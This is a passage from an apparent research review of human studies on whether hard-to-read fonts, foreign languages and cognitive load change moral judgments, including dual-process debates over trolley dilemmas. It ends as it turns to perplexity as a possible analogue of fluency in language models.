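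Mohsenin and Munz designed the last experiment to reconcile these results with the failed replications. Participants saw two toasters, one of them recommended, and either chose one to buy or said which had the better features. Among those choosing what to buy, the hard font raised the share who took the recommended toaster from 19.9% to 40.4%. Among those comparing features, the share who wrongly named the recommended one rose from 9.9% to 15.9%, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that difficulty encourages shortcuts when a good-enough answer will do and has no detectable effect when there is a correct one. The evidence for a difference between the two tasks is modest (p = 0.03), and participants comparing features also tended to make more mistakes with the hard font.

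Human studies therefore give almost no support to the prediction that difficult text makes language models think more carefully. The shopping experiments suggest that awkward wording might instead make a model rely more on surface signs, such as an alarming word. But people probably take shortcuts to save effort, and it isn't clear that shortcuts would save a model any.

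## Do hard-to-read text and foreign languages change moral judgments?

Adam Alter reported in 2007 that faint print helped students solve maths problems. *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer* (Laham, Alter and Goodwin, 2009) tested whether print could also change moral judgments. People read descriptions of wrongful acts in easy and hard fonts and rated how wrong each act was. They judged an act less harshly when its description was unexpectedly easy to read.

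The blog post *The Deceptiveness of Sin* (2009) quotes the paper's list of the six acts: a punch thrown in a bar, a teacher burning the Australian flag in front of a class, a family eating their dog after it died, vandalism of a memorial, a man taunting Jewish sports fans by imitating Hitler, and a passionate kiss between a brother and sister. Each participant read three in an easy font and three in a hard one.

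Some descriptions were about as easy to read as the ones before them, while others followed a switch of font. The discrepancy account predicts an effect after a switch, and in that condition participants rated acts in the easy font as less wrong than acts in the hard font. Laham and colleagues concluded that surprising ease had made acts seem milder, not that surprising difficulty had made them seem worse. They explained that easy reading feels slightly pleasant and that this feeling affects how people react to the act.

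Nadarevic and Kroneisen (2020), in *Easy on the mind, easy on the wrongdoer?*, looked for this effect in five studies with 694 participants in total and found it in none of them. Two studies varied the background behind the text, two varied the font, and the last varied the spaces between words. The studies covered breaches of social convention as well as moral wrongs. Such an effect would be unusually clean evidence for the ease prediction, because only the appearance of the words changes.

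The five studies averaged about 140 people each, so any one of them could have missed a small effect, but all five are less likely to have missed an effect large enough to matter in practice. Participants' emotional reactions to the scenarios strongly affected how wrong they judged the acts to be, so the ratings weren't just noise. Nadarevic and Kroneisen concluded that their results cast "very strong doubt" on the idea that ease of reading affects moral judgments.

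### Corporate misconduct in a hard font

One later set of experiments did find an effect of fonts, but in the opposite direction. In *Fluency and the perceived ethicality of corporate social (ir)responsibility*, Grolleau, Mzoughi and Wright (2022) found that corporate misconduct seemed slightly less unethical in a hard-to-read font. They argue that difficulty makes people think more carefully, which weakens their first emotional reaction and leads them to consider possible reasons for the misconduct. For example, a company might pollute to stay competitive and protect jobs.

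In the first experiment, 470 people in Algeria and France read about companies in either Arial or Brush Script, a font that imitates handwriting. Some read about misconduct, such as paying traffickers to supply cheap refugee workers, and others about good conduct, such as donating to refugee charities. In the second experiment, 503 people online read about a car company that had either won environmental awards or paid millions in fines for breaking environmental rules. The table shows average ratings on a seven-point scale, where higher means more ethical.

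| Conduct | Easy font | Hard font |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct, first experiment | 2.13 | 2.49 |
| Misconduct, second experiment | 1.81 | 2.29 |
| Good conduct, first experiment | 5.45 | 5.36 |
| Good conduct, second experiment | 6.10 | 5.98 |

The difference for misconduct was borderline in the first experiment (p = 0.05) and clearer in the second (p = 0.003). The difference for good conduct was not significant in either experiment. In a third experiment, with 708 people, the font affected only those who strongly agreed that right and wrong depend on the situation. Even among them, the effect on judgments of misconduct was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.09).

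These experiments count against a simple version of the ease prediction, in which acts always seem more wrong when the text describing them is hard to read. They don't directly contradict Laham and colleagues, because each participant saw only one font, so there was no surprising change in font.

The evidence that careful thought caused the difference is weak. In the second experiment, participants rated the company and then agreed or disagreed with statements about how hard they had thought, such as "It took me time to deliberate". Someone who had struggled to read Brush Script might well agree without having thought any harder about ethics. These reports statistically accounted for only a small part of the font's effect. Deliberation also doesn't reliably soften judgments. In a 2020 study by Daniel Effron and Medha Raj, people condemned the sharing of fake news more when they had to think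 deliberately than when they relied on intuition.

Careless reading may partly explain these results. All four averages in the table moved towards the middle of the scale in the hard font, as they would if some people had skimmed the text and given noncommittal ratings. In the third experiment, people who thought morality depends on the situation also rated good conduct as less ethical in the hard font. However, careless reading alone should have moved the ratings of good conduct about as much as those of misconduct, and in the first two experiments the ratings of good conduct moved only about a quarter as much.

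### Dilemmas in faint print

Judging someone else's wrongdoing is different from deciding what to do in a dilemma, where refusing to harm one person leaves others worse off. Spears, Fernández-Linsenbarth and colleagues (2018), in *Disfluent fonts lead to more utilitarian decisions in moral dilemmas*, tested whether faint print affects these decisions. They expected it to make readers think more carefully, which under Joshua Greene's dual-process model should produce more utilitarian responses. The ease prediction is fewer utilitarian responses, because a killing that is hard to read about should seem more wrong.

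The participants, 51 psychology students in Granada, each read one set of dilemmas in clear print and another in pale grey italics. In one dilemma, they imagined hiding with a group of people and smothering their own crying baby so that nobody would find them. They rated how appropriate the proposed action was from 1 to 6. Ratings averaged 3.29 for the pale grey italics and 3.01 for the clear print.

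But the difference came entirely from students who started with the faint print. They averaged about 3.6 on those dilemmas and 3.1 on the clear ones that followed. Students who started with clear print averaged just under 3.0 on both sets. This pattern fits poorly with the discrepancy account, which predicts that faint print matters most to people who have just read clear print. When Spears and colleagues compared only each student's first set, the difference was of borderline significance (p = 0.05).

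The students didn't take reliably longer to read the faint dilemmas, and their mood was no worse afterwards. Spears and colleagues use this to rule out slow reading and bad mood as causes of the effect. It also leaves the verdicts as the only sign that the students thought harder. With so few students and only two basic dilemmas, each in two versions, the study is weak support for the effort prediction, especially since hard-to-read fonts have mostly failed to improve reasoning in other studies.

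### Dilemmas in a foreign language

Reading in a foreign language is also harder, and researchers have studied its effect on moral judgment far more than the effect of fonts. *Your Morals Depend on Language* (Costa, Foucart and colleagues, 2014) found that people were more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they used a foreign language. According to the review chapter *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* (2026), half the participants in that study were Spanish speakers using English and half were English speakers using Spanish. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to one particular language or its culture.

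The foreign-language effect is clearest in the footbridge dilemma, where the bystander must push a man to his death. In *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment*, Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian (2015) pooled the studies available at the time and found a moderate effect for this dilemma (d = 0.52). The effect was small and might have been zero for the switch dilemma, where the bystander diverts the trolley with a lever (d = 0.11).

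Costa and colleagues' explanation is that a foreign language dulls people's horror at pushing the man, which may make it easier for them to accept the action that saves more lives. Some physiological evidence supports the idea that a foreign language dulls emotion. Words such as "death" and "cancer" produce a weaker skin response, a common measure of arousal, in a language people learned at school than in their native one. However, Geipel and colleagues found that a foreign language reduced emotion in both dilemmas but changed verdicts only in the footbridge dilemma. The reduction in emotion did not statistically account for the change in verdicts.

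Another explanation, based on the effort prediction, is that the extra difficulty makes people deliberate. But using a foreign language usually doesn't change how well people solve abstract logical or numerical problems, where more deliberation ought to help. And if understanding a foreign language takes up working memory, the load prediction implies that people will deliberate less and therefore give *fewer* utilitarian responses.

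Geipel and colleagues propose instead that moral and social rules come to mind less readily in a foreign language. In their experiments, language affected judgments about a lost wallet, which is not a very emotional case, but not about smothering a crying baby. Emotion alone doesn't easily explain this pattern. Their proposal doesn't easily explain the baby result either, because smothering a child breaks one of the strongest moral rules.

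### Separating consequences, rules and inaction

Standard dilemmas can't settle this dispute, because the same answer can have several causes. Someone who approves of pushing the man may care more about saving lives, care less about the rule against killing, or prefer acting to doing nothing. The psychologist Bertram Gawronski and colleagues introduced the CNI model in 2017 to separate these possibilities. The letters stand for sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for inaction.

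Researchers need four versions of each dilemma to use the model. The action either breaks a moral rule or follows one, and it does either more good than harm or more harm than good. For example, a hospital director must decide what to do about a student with a dangerous, contagious virus. In one version, the director could give her a medicine that would kill her but protect other people, which breaks a rule but does more good than harm. In another, the director could send her home for treatment, which would save her life but might spread the virus. This follows a duty to help but does more harm than good.

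The model treats each answer as the result of up to three steps. With probability C, a person goes by consequences and approves if the benefits exceed the costs. Otherwise, with probability N, the person goes by the moral rule and approves if the action follows it. A person who does neither rejects the action with probability I and approves it with probability 1 − I. For an action that breaks a rule for a greater benefit, as in the footbridge dilemma, this gives:

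P(approve) = C + (1 − C) × (1 − N) × (1 − I)

Suppose that C is 0.2, N is 0.5 and I is 0.6. Then 36% of answers approve, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.36. Now suppose that 44% approve when people read the dilemma in a foreign language. Three different changes could each produce the 44%, as the first row of this made-up example shows, but they affect the other versions differently.

| Version | Starting values | C rises to 0.3 | N falls to 0.25 | I falls to 0.4 |
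|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a rule, benefits greater | 36% | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Breaks a rule, costs greater | 16% | 14% | 24% | 24% |
| Follows a rule, benefits greater | 76% | 79% | 64% | 84% |
| Follows a rule, costs greater | 56% | 49% | 44% | 64% |

A foreign language should probably raise C if the deliberation explanation is right, and should lower N if the access explanation is right. *Does foreign language alter moral judgments?* (Nadarevic, Klein and Dierolf, 2021) reports two preregistered studies designed to test these predictions, in which German speakers read dilemmas in either German or English.

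In the first study, 64 people each judged eight dilemmas in all four versions. On the standard versions, the English readers made slightly fewer utilitarian choices overall than the German readers, but the difference was not significant. Only 4% of the English readers approved of pushing the man off the footbridge, compared with 17% of the German readers. The two groups did not differ reliably on any of the CNI model's three quantities, though sensitivity to consequences was somewhat lower in English.

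Reading 32 similar dilemmas may have made people inattentive, so in the second study 505 people each judged only four. This time English readers made slightly more utilitarian choices on the standard versions, but again the overall difference wasn't significant. The difference was significant for only one dilemma, about torturing a suspected kidnapper to find missing children, where 72% of English readers and 54% of German readers approved (p = 0.049). Sensitivity to consequences was now significantly higher in English, but the model fitted the combined data poorly, so that result is less trustworthy.

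Participants understood the dilemmas about equally well in German and English, though their English was clearly weaker. Nadarevic and colleagues concluded that any effect of the foreign language must be quite small, or fragile and dependent on context.

In 2019 Michał Białek and colleagues got a different result. Using the CNI model with Polish speakers, they found that a foreign language made people less sensitive to both consequences and rules. One possible explanation is that some people had trouble understanding the dilemmas and guessed, which would lower both sensitivities. Guessing would also raise approval of pushing the man in the footbridge dilemma, because most people oppose it. But guessing probably isn't the whole explanation, because it should also reduce approval in the switch dilemma, where most people are in favour, and the pooled studies don't show that.

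### What the pooled studies show

Meta-analyses of the foreign-language effect mostly agree that it exists and is small. Circi and colleagues (2021) estimated it at 0.22, on a scale much like d. *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) combined 46 samples with 9,672 participants and found an effect of 0.23. The effect was 0.32 for dilemmas like the footbridge, where the person must do the harm directly, but there was no reliable effect for dilemmas like the switch or for judgments of everyday behaviour. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research with the CNI model, casts more doubt on the effect, citing a meta-analysis in which even the effect for direct harm fell below the usual threshold for a small effect.

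Researchers disagree about when the effect occurs. Circi and colleagues found an effect of 0.30 when the native and foreign languages were dissimilar, like English and Spanish, and 0.06 when they were similar, like English and German. That could explain why Nadarevic and colleagues found so little effect among German speakers. But Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference between language families, and nobody has a good explanation for why similarity would matter if skill in the language does not.

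The evidence on language proficiency is also mixed. Circi and colleagues found that it made no difference, but Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, found that more proficient speakers were less likely to choose the utilitarian option. They suspect this is because proficient speakers are more emotionally attached to the language, not because they understand the dilemma better. The foreign-language effect doesn't seem to require classroom learning. Sorokowski and Białek studied 103 Tanzanians who spoke Chagga natively and had picked up Swahili informally. When judging in Swahili, participants rated people who sacrificed one person to save others as more moral and braver.

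It is hard to derive a prediction about language models from any of this. The explanations for the effect in humans depend on where and how a person learned each language, so a difference in a model's verdicts between languages isn't by itself evidence of the same effect.

### Ease and wrongness

In the foreign-language studies most relevant to the ease prediction, people judge wrongdoing directly. If ease makes acts seem less wrong, acts should seem worse in a foreign language. *Foreign Language Effects on Judgment and Decision Making* describes several studies in which acts ranging from queue-jumping to selfishly motivated murder seemed less wrong instead. Harmful lies also seemed more acceptable in a foreign language, while well-meant lies seemed less acceptable, which suggests that people apply social rules less firmly. Zhu and colleagues' null result for everyday behaviour casts doubt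 on how general these effects are, but none of these studies suggests that difficulty generally makes acts seem more wrong.

There is almost no human evidence left that wrongdoing seems less wrong when the description is easy to read. The claim rests mainly on an experiment by Laham and colleagues, which five later studies failed to replicate. A different kind of ease may have more support. In 2011 Tine De Bock and colleagues found that immoral behaviour seemed more acceptable on a red background than on a green one, and moral behaviour the reverse. They attributed this to how well the colour fitted the behaviour, though the colours' own meanings may also have affected the judgments.

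The best remaining evidence comes from a study of repetition. Pillai, Fazio and Effron sent 607 American adults text messages with news headlines about corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals. After 15 days, participants rated the wrongdoings they had repeatedly read about as less unethical than new ones. Repetition may have made the headlines easier to process, as it seems to for trivia statements. But people may also get less angry each time they read about the same misdeed, and emotion was the strong influence on judgments of wrongness in Nadarevic and Kroneisen's studies. Either way, reading about the same wrongdoing several times is quite different from reading one request in familiar wording.

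## Does cognitive load change people's moral judgments?

Hard-to-read print and foreign languages could make people deliberate more or less, so a change in their verdicts is hard to interpret. Giving people a second task interferes with deliberation more directly, and Joshua Greene's theory makes a fairly clear prediction about its effect. *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction* (Greene, 2009) divides the theory into two claims. The first is that emotion makes people disapprove of acts like pushing the man off the footbridge, and the second is that controlled reasoning leads them to approve of a harmful act when it does more good than harm.

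If both of Greene's claims are right, a task that fills working memory should make utilitarian answers slower, rarer or both, and it shouldn't slow deontological answers. Experiments with load mainly test the claim about reasoning. Greene could be right about emotion but wrong about reasoning if someone can recoil from pushing the man and still see, without effort, that five deaths are worse than one.

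### Slower answers, but the same answers

In a 2001 study, Greene and his colleagues first looked for evidence in brain scans and response times. They called dilemmas like the footbridge "personal", because the person deciding would seriously injure a particular victim rather than just deflect an existing threat. They called the others, like the switch, "impersonal". Personal dilemmas produced more activity in brain areas that researchers linked to emotion, and impersonal ones produced more in areas linked to working memory. But as Quinlan and Cohen point out, the scans compared kinds of dilemma, so they didn't show that people who approve of an act use different brain areas from people who disapprove of it.

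In data from Greene's group, people took longer to approve of a personal harm than to disapprove of one, which seemed to show that approving meant reasoning past an emotional reaction. McGuire and three colleagues reanalysed the data one dilemma at a time and found that the difference came from a few dilemmas in which almost nobody approved, because the harm had no good justification. People rejected those acts quickly, which lowered the average time for disapproval. Without those dilemmas the difference disappeared, and Greene accepted that his group had misread the data.

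By then his group had run a better test, published in 2008. They used only dilemmas that people usually disagree about and in which a harmful act would clearly save more people. The 82 participants read each dilemma as it appeared on a screen one character at a time. In the load condition, digits scrolled past underneath, and participants had to press a key whenever they saw a 5.

Utilitarian answers took about 0.75 seconds longer under load, while deontological answers took no longer. However, people gave utilitarian answers about as often with the second task as without it. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* relays the researchers' explanation that people overcame the distraction to reach the answer they favoured. That may be true, but it weakens the test, because the theory then fits the results whether or not load changes people's verdicts.

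The delay could have a simpler cause than a conflict between two processes. People tend to answer slowly when they are torn or when their answer is unusual for the case. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues, 2016) describes work by the psychologist Jonathan Baron and colleagues, who found that utilitarian and deontological answers take equally long when a dilemma splits people evenly. A later analysis of 26 experiments found that response time did not reliably predict which answer a person gives.

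Greene's data partly fit this. Without load, participants who often gave utilitarian answers gave them faster than deontological ones, while those who rarely gave utilitarian answers gave them more slowly. But load slowed utilitarian answers in both groups, so how unusual an answer is can't fully explain the effect. This was one experiment with 82 people, and later attempts to reproduce effects of load and time pressure on moral judgment have often failed.

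### One life for five, or for five hundred

Some later experiments did find that load changes verdicts. In *Efficient Kill-Save Ratios Ease Up the Cognitive Demands on Counterintuitive Moral Utilitarianism*, Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) varied whether killing one person would save five people or 500. Participants saw an array of dots, judged a dilemma and then reproduced the array from memory. With more dots to remember, fewer people approved of killing one to save five, but the number of dots made no difference when the killing would save 500.

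Psychologists disagree about what this means. Suppose, hypothetically, that 70% of people approve in every condition except when people under heavy load consider killing one person to save five, where only 50% approve. Trémolière and Bonnefon compare heavy load with light load. They interpret the pattern as showing that accepting an ordinary trade-off takes mental effort, but that accepting one takes no effort when the benefit is large enough.

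Quinlan and Cohen report an argument from critics who compare five lives with 500. The number of lives affects the judgments of people under a heavy cognitive load, but not of those under a light one. This is odd if controlled reasoning weighs lives, because people with working memory to spare should be the ones who respond to a hundredfold increase. In experiments with time pressure, too, the number mattered only to people in a hurry.

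A supporter of Greene could answer that people who still object after careful thought object on principle, so the prospect of saving more lives doesn't change their minds. The critics also go too far when they conclude that load made people more willing to sacrifice someone. As Quinlan and Cohen describe the results, load lowered approval in one case and raised it in none. But even the original reading poses a difficulty for a strict version of Greene's theory, because on that reading people can reach a utilitarian verdict without effort.

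### A larger test

Many of these experiments were small, but Tinghög and colleagues recruited just over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. They gave each participant four dilemmas, including the switch and the footbridge. In the fumes dilemma, a hospital watchman can divert deadly fumes from a room with three patients into a room with one. In the lifeboat dilemma, passengers can keep an overloaded boat afloat by throwing an injured person overboard.

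An experiment on response time included 1,102 participants. Half had to answer each dilemma within 35 seconds, and the other half had to wait 35 seconds before answering. The remaining 311 participants, all students in Sweden, took part in an experiment on cognitive load. Some watched a silent video while trying to ignore words on the screen, then judged the dilemmas. Others did the same but also had to remember a seven-digit number as they answered. Comparison groups watched the video without being told to ignore the words, and had only an easy number to remember. The table shows how many people said the harmful act was morally right.

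| Dilemma | Time pressure | Enforced delay | Load | Little or no load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 66% | 59% | 67% | 72% |
| Footbridge | 25% | 15% | 9% | 11% |
| Fumes | 59% | 55% | 69% | 80% |
| Lifeboat, victim will die anyway | 46% | 51% | 73% | 70% |
| Lifeboat, victim might live | not used | not used | 23% | 18% |
| Average | 48.6% | 45.3% | 46.0% | 50.7% |

Neither average difference was statistically significant. Greene's theory predicts fewer utilitarian answers under time pressure, especially in the footbridge dilemma, but the share of such answers in that dilemma rose from 15% to 25%, the clearest effect in the study. People in a hurry may have misread the text and guessed, which would push a figure as low as 15% towards 50%. However, guessing can't explain the result in the switch dilemma, where time pressure moved the figure further from 50%.

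The 35-second limit may have been too long to stop people deliberating. Tinghög and colleagues checked their method in a separate session, with a puzzle about drawing jellybeans that has a tempting wrong answer. More people chose the wrong answer under time pressure (34%, compared with 18%). But they had only seven seconds in that session, so the check doesn't show that the longer limit worked for the dilemmas.

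The results for load are much less certain than those for time. Quinlan and Cohen say that low statistical power can't explain the lack of an effect in a study of this size, but the load experiment had only 311 participants. With that many, Tinghög and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, and would probably have missed a smaller one. The average fell by nearly five percentage points under load, as Greene would predict, but most of the fall came from the switch and fumes dilemmas. These dilemmas are impersonal, so his theory expects little emotional resistance for reasoning to overcome.

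### Adding up the evidence

A small effect of load might show up only when researchers combine many experiments. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction on moral judgments* (Rehren, 2024) pooled 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The experimenters gave people a second task, tired or stressed them beforehand, told or prompted them to think carefully or rely on intuition, or controlled how long they had to answer.

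Overall, people with more opportunity or encouragement to deliberate gave slightly more utilitarian answers. The effect was tiny, at 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 0.12 (p = 0.057). None of the four methods, including cognitive load, had a significant effect on its own.

Even the small overall figure is probably too high. Small studies whose results went against Greene's theory were mostly missing from the published literature. When Rehren used a standard method to fill in the missing studies, the estimate fell to −0.02. Another method gave −0.11, a significant effect opposite to the one Greene's theory predicts, but that method tends to overcorrect. Houston's 2010 Harvard master's thesis, *Short-Term Retention, Time Pressure, and Accessibility Tasks*, for example, never reached a journal. It reports four online experiments with 686 participants in total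 and concludes that the tasks did not interfere with utilitarian judgments.

Supporters of the theory have objected that impersonal dilemmas are a poor test of it. But the effect was just 0.03 in studies that used only personal dilemmas, and 0.05 in those that used only personal dilemmas on which people disagree. Another objection is that the methods may have failed to change how much people deliberated. This has a little support, because studies that checked their method and found that it worked had a significant average effect of 0.11, although this did not differ reliably from the effect in the other studies. Experiments that combined several methods should have had the strongest influence on deliberation, but their average effect was −0.09.

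If most of the methods did fail, the experiments would be uninformative, and Greene couldn't count the positive results as support either. Rehren makes a similar point about trolley cases. He is persuaded that they are a bad measure of utilitarian thinking, but most of the evidence for the theory also comes from such cases.

### What people answer first

Most of these experiments recorded only a person's final answer to each dilemma, so they can't show how that answer developed. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys came closer to showing this in 2019 by asking participants to answer each dilemma twice. Participants gave the first response that came to mind as quickly as they could, then saw the dilemma again, thought it over and gave a final response. In one experiment with 101 people, the researchers also made it harder to deliberate before the first response by adding a deadline and a pattern of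 dots to remember.

If utilitarian answers come from reasoning that overrides an emotional reaction, most people whose final answer is utilitarian should have started with a deontological one. The table shows how often each sequence of first and final answers occurred, using figures from Quinlan and Cohen. The last figure is what remains after subtracting the others from the total.

| First answer | Final answer | Share of responses |
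|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | about 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | about 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | about 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | about 5% |

Nearly nine in ten of the final utilitarian answers had been utilitarian from the start. This is evidence against the idea that utilitarian answers usually take deliberation. But the correction that Greene describes did sometimes happen. About half of the initial deontological answers changed, compared with about one in sixteen of the utilitarian ones, and the share of utilitarian answers rose from roughly 79% to 85%. People who changed their answers may have been reasoning, or they may have taken being asked again as a hint that their first answer was wrong.

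De Neys had already found signs that people sense the appeal of saving more lives even when they reject the sacrifice. In *Dual processes and moral conflict* (2017), he and Michał Białek compared ordinary dilemmas with no-conflict versions, in which the harmful act would not save more lives. People who gave deontological answers were still sensitive to the difference, and load did not reduce this sensitivity. They seem to have noticed, without deliberating, that rejecting the sacrifice meant saving fewer lives.

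Bago and De Neys explain these results with a hybrid model, in which a dilemma can trigger a utilitarian and a deontological intuition at the same time. The stronger intuition determines the first answer. Deliberation rarely changes that answer if one intuition is much stronger, but can change it in either direction if the two are close in strength.

The hybrid model is still a dual-process theory because it distinguishes intuition from deliberation, but it drops the assumption that each process produces its own kind of verdict. It also makes the effect of load much harder to predict. Load should keep people closer to their first answer, which depends on which intuition the dilemma makes stronger. Unless researchers measure that strength separately, the model can accommodate an increase, a decrease or no change in utilitarian answers.

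### When load makes people more utilitarian

Zheng and colleagues tried to predict where load would matter. They gave 102 students in China four dilemmas, each in an action and an omission version, while the students remembered a simple or a complicated pattern of dots. In the action version of the trolley case, the student could divert the trolley, killing one person to save five. In the omission version, a friend was about to divert it and the student could stop the friend, so the utilitarian choice was to do nothing.

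The researchers reasoned that people hesitate to kill someone themselves because they think about being responsible, which takes effort. They predicted that load would interrupt this thinking and make people more willing to act. Letting a friend act involves less responsibility, so they expected load to make little difference there. The results from the 97 students who remembered the patterns well enough matched these predictions. In the action version, 57% of choices were utilitarian with the easy pattern and 71% with the hard one (p = 0.035). In the omission version, the shares were 75% and 70%, which was not a reliable difference.

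In a second experiment, with 100 students, the dilemmas involved a member of the participant's family, either as the person who would die or as one of the victims. Participants agreed to the sacrifice in about 34% of cases with the easy pattern and 50% with the hard one. The effect appeared when they imagined being a railway employee or a hospital security guard, but not when they imagined commanding a military base or leading an expedition. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a leader's duty to the group gives people a strong intuition in favour of the group, so load has little effect on their judgments.

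Greene's theory predicts the opposite of both main results, but it isn't clear that they support the hybrid model in particular. That model predicts more utilitarian answers under load only if thinking about responsibility is assumed to be effortful. With a different assumption, it could have predicted fewer. The explanation of the leadership roles also rests on a single story for each role, and the stories differed in more than the role. Both experiments were small, and the students read the background of each dilemma before they saw the dots, so some may have decided before the load began.

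Rehren pooled only studies of what people think is right, so he left out studies like this one, which ask what people *would do*. The difference may matter, because a person can believe that diverting the trolley is right and still doubt that they could bring themselves to do it.

### Could there be just one process?

Quinlan and Cohen think the whole argument about which process produces which answer rests on a mistake. They argue that a psychologist can infer a kind of reasoning from a choice only by making three assumptions, which they call exclusivity (there are only two kinds of reasoning), prescription (each kind always leads to the same choice) and infallibility (people make no errors). Suppose that load lowers approval of pushing the man from 40% to 30%. It follows that a tenth of the participants switched from utilitarian to deontological reasoning only if all three assumptions hold.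 Those participants might instead have followed some other principle, reached the opposite verdict by the same reasoning, or made more mistakes because they were distracted.

According to Quinlan and Cohen, the CNI model has the same problem. It separates three influences where Greene has two: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to rules and a preference for inaction. But it still assumes that a person who goes by consequences always picks the option with the best ones, and it counts any other choice as a sign that the person wasn't going by consequences at all.

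One proposed alternative is a single process with a shifting response bias. On this account, people in a dilemma compare how valuable the options seem to them. Evidence for each option builds up in noisy steps, and people answer when it reaches a threshold. A bias moves the starting point closer to one answer. For example, people may be especially afraid of killing someone by mistake, so they start closer to doing nothing.

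A simplified version shows how much this can matter. A counter moves up one step with probability 0.55 and down one step with probability 0.45. The person acts if it reaches +5 and does nothing if it reaches −5. If r is 0.45/0.55 and k is the number of steps between the starting point and −5, then:

P(act) = (1 − rᵏ) / (1 − r¹⁰)

When the starting point is 0, k is 5 and the person acts about 73% of the time. When it is −2, k is 3 and the person acts about 52% of the time. The evidence and the process are the same in both cases. The lower starting point also makes decisions to act slower, on average, than decisions to do nothing. So a difference in verdicts or in speed is not enough to show that people are using two kinds of reasoning.

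Load may have made students readier to act in the first of Zheng and colleagues' experiments. Students under load were more willing to divert the trolley (71% compared with 57%) and slightly, though not reliably, more willing to stop a friend from diverting it (30% compared with 25%). A greater readiness to act doesn't explain the second experiment, where load made people more willing to sacrifice a relative whether or not they had to act.

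Response bias also doesn't easily explain Greene's 2008 result. If load had shifted people's starting point towards doing nothing, utilitarian answers should have become slower and rarer, and deontological answers faster. Utilitarian answers did become slower, and deontological answers became slightly but not significantly faster. But the experiment found no drop in the number of utilitarian answers, though with only 82 participants it could have missed a small one.

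### The case for keeping two processes

Greene's theory needs weaker assumptions than Quinlan and Cohen attribute to it. It can predict an average difference between groups if controlled reasoning leads to utilitarian answers more often than emotion does. Some people can make mistakes or follow other principles, as long as load doesn't change how often they do. Quinlan and Cohen acknowledge that supporters describe the theory in this looser way, but argue that the experiments still treat each answer as a direct sign of the process behind it. They also ask supporters to name a result that would refute the theory. A large, well-checked experiment in which load made utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas more common ought to qualify, but supporters would have to agree to that beforehand.

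The best reply to the critics comes from evidence unrelated to cognitive load. Greene cites three studies of patients whose neurological conditions affect their emotions, and in all three the patients gave more utilitarian answers. In the most striking study, people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area involved in emotional reactions, gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as healthy people did. If emotion stops most people from approving of pushing the man, people who lack that emotion should approve more often. A single process could produce the same result if the damage changed how people value the options or set their bias, but Greene predicted the result, and the single-process account has to be adjusted to fit it.

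The evidence from patients supports Greene's claim about emotion much more than his claim about reasoning. It shows that people accept more sacrifices when an emotional reaction is missing, but not that accepting one takes effort. For the claim about reasoning, Greene relies on brain scans, his load experiment and studies of individual differences. In the scans, an area associated with cognitive control was more active when people gave utilitarian answers to difficult dilemmas, but Quinlan and Cohen reply that the same area is active in many kinds of decision. For individual differences, Greene cites a study of working memory capacity, but Tinghög and colleagues say that the same study found no general effect of working memory capacity on moral judgment.

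Greene has since softened his position, concluding in *Dual-process moral judgment beyond fast and slow* (2023) that the theory "gets much right, but needs revision".

### Which claims survive?

A second task doesn't reliably make people give fewer utilitarian answers, so the load prediction fails in its most useful form. The best estimate of the combined effect of load, time pressure and similar methods is close to zero. Load may still have an effect in particular kinds of dilemma, but experiments have found changes in both directions. The claim that load slows utilitarian answers has slightly better support, because Greene's group found the slowing both in people who often gave such answers and in people who rarely did. But that claim still rests mostly on their one small study, and it concerns how long people take to decide, not what they decide.

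The evidence supports only a weaker version of the deliberation prediction, which is that extra time can change a verdict without changing it in a predictable direction. In Bago and De Neys's experiments, people who thought again usually kept their answer, and those who changed it moved towards the utilitarian option about twice as often as away from it. But in Tinghög and colleagues' study, people forced to wait before answering were, if anything, less utilitarian than people in a hurry.

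Even if cognitive load reliably changed people's moral judgments, that would not show that deliberation improves them. De Neys (2020), in *Morality, Normativity, and the Good System 2 Fallacy*, argues that psychologists have wrongly assumed that deliberate thinking is correct by definition. Researchers can check whether people who think longer about the bat-and-ball problem get the right answer. The footbridge dilemma has no agreed right answer, so the same experiment can show only that people answered differently. Tests of language models can partly avoid this problem by using requests that people agree are harmful or harmless. But if a crowded prompt changes how often a model refuses these requests, the research on people gives little reason to attribute the change to reduced deliberation.

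## Do language models have anything like fluency, and does it sway their judgments?

Researchers can calculate how predictable a sentence was to a language model, but they can't reliably find out whether it felt easy to the model, or whether it felt like anything. The usual measure of predictability is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns the text a higher probability.

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To calculate perplexity, researchers take the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next and combine them. For a text of T tokens, w₁ to w_T:

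PPL = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1}))

Here p is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it, and Σ sums the logarithms over the whole text. The formula is the same as multiplying the T probabilities together, taking the T-th root and dividing 1 by the result.

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, the fourth root of that is about 0.45, and the perplexity is the reciprocal of the root, about 2.2. If the probabilities for a second sentence are 0.05, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.1, its perplexity is about 17.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing between two equally likely tokens in the first sentence and eighteen in the second.

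### What perplexity shares with fluency

Perplexity and fluency both track familiarity. People read common phrases quickly, and these phrases have low perplexity for language models. Perplexity is closest to the unfelt kind of fluency that Winkielman and colleagues allow for.

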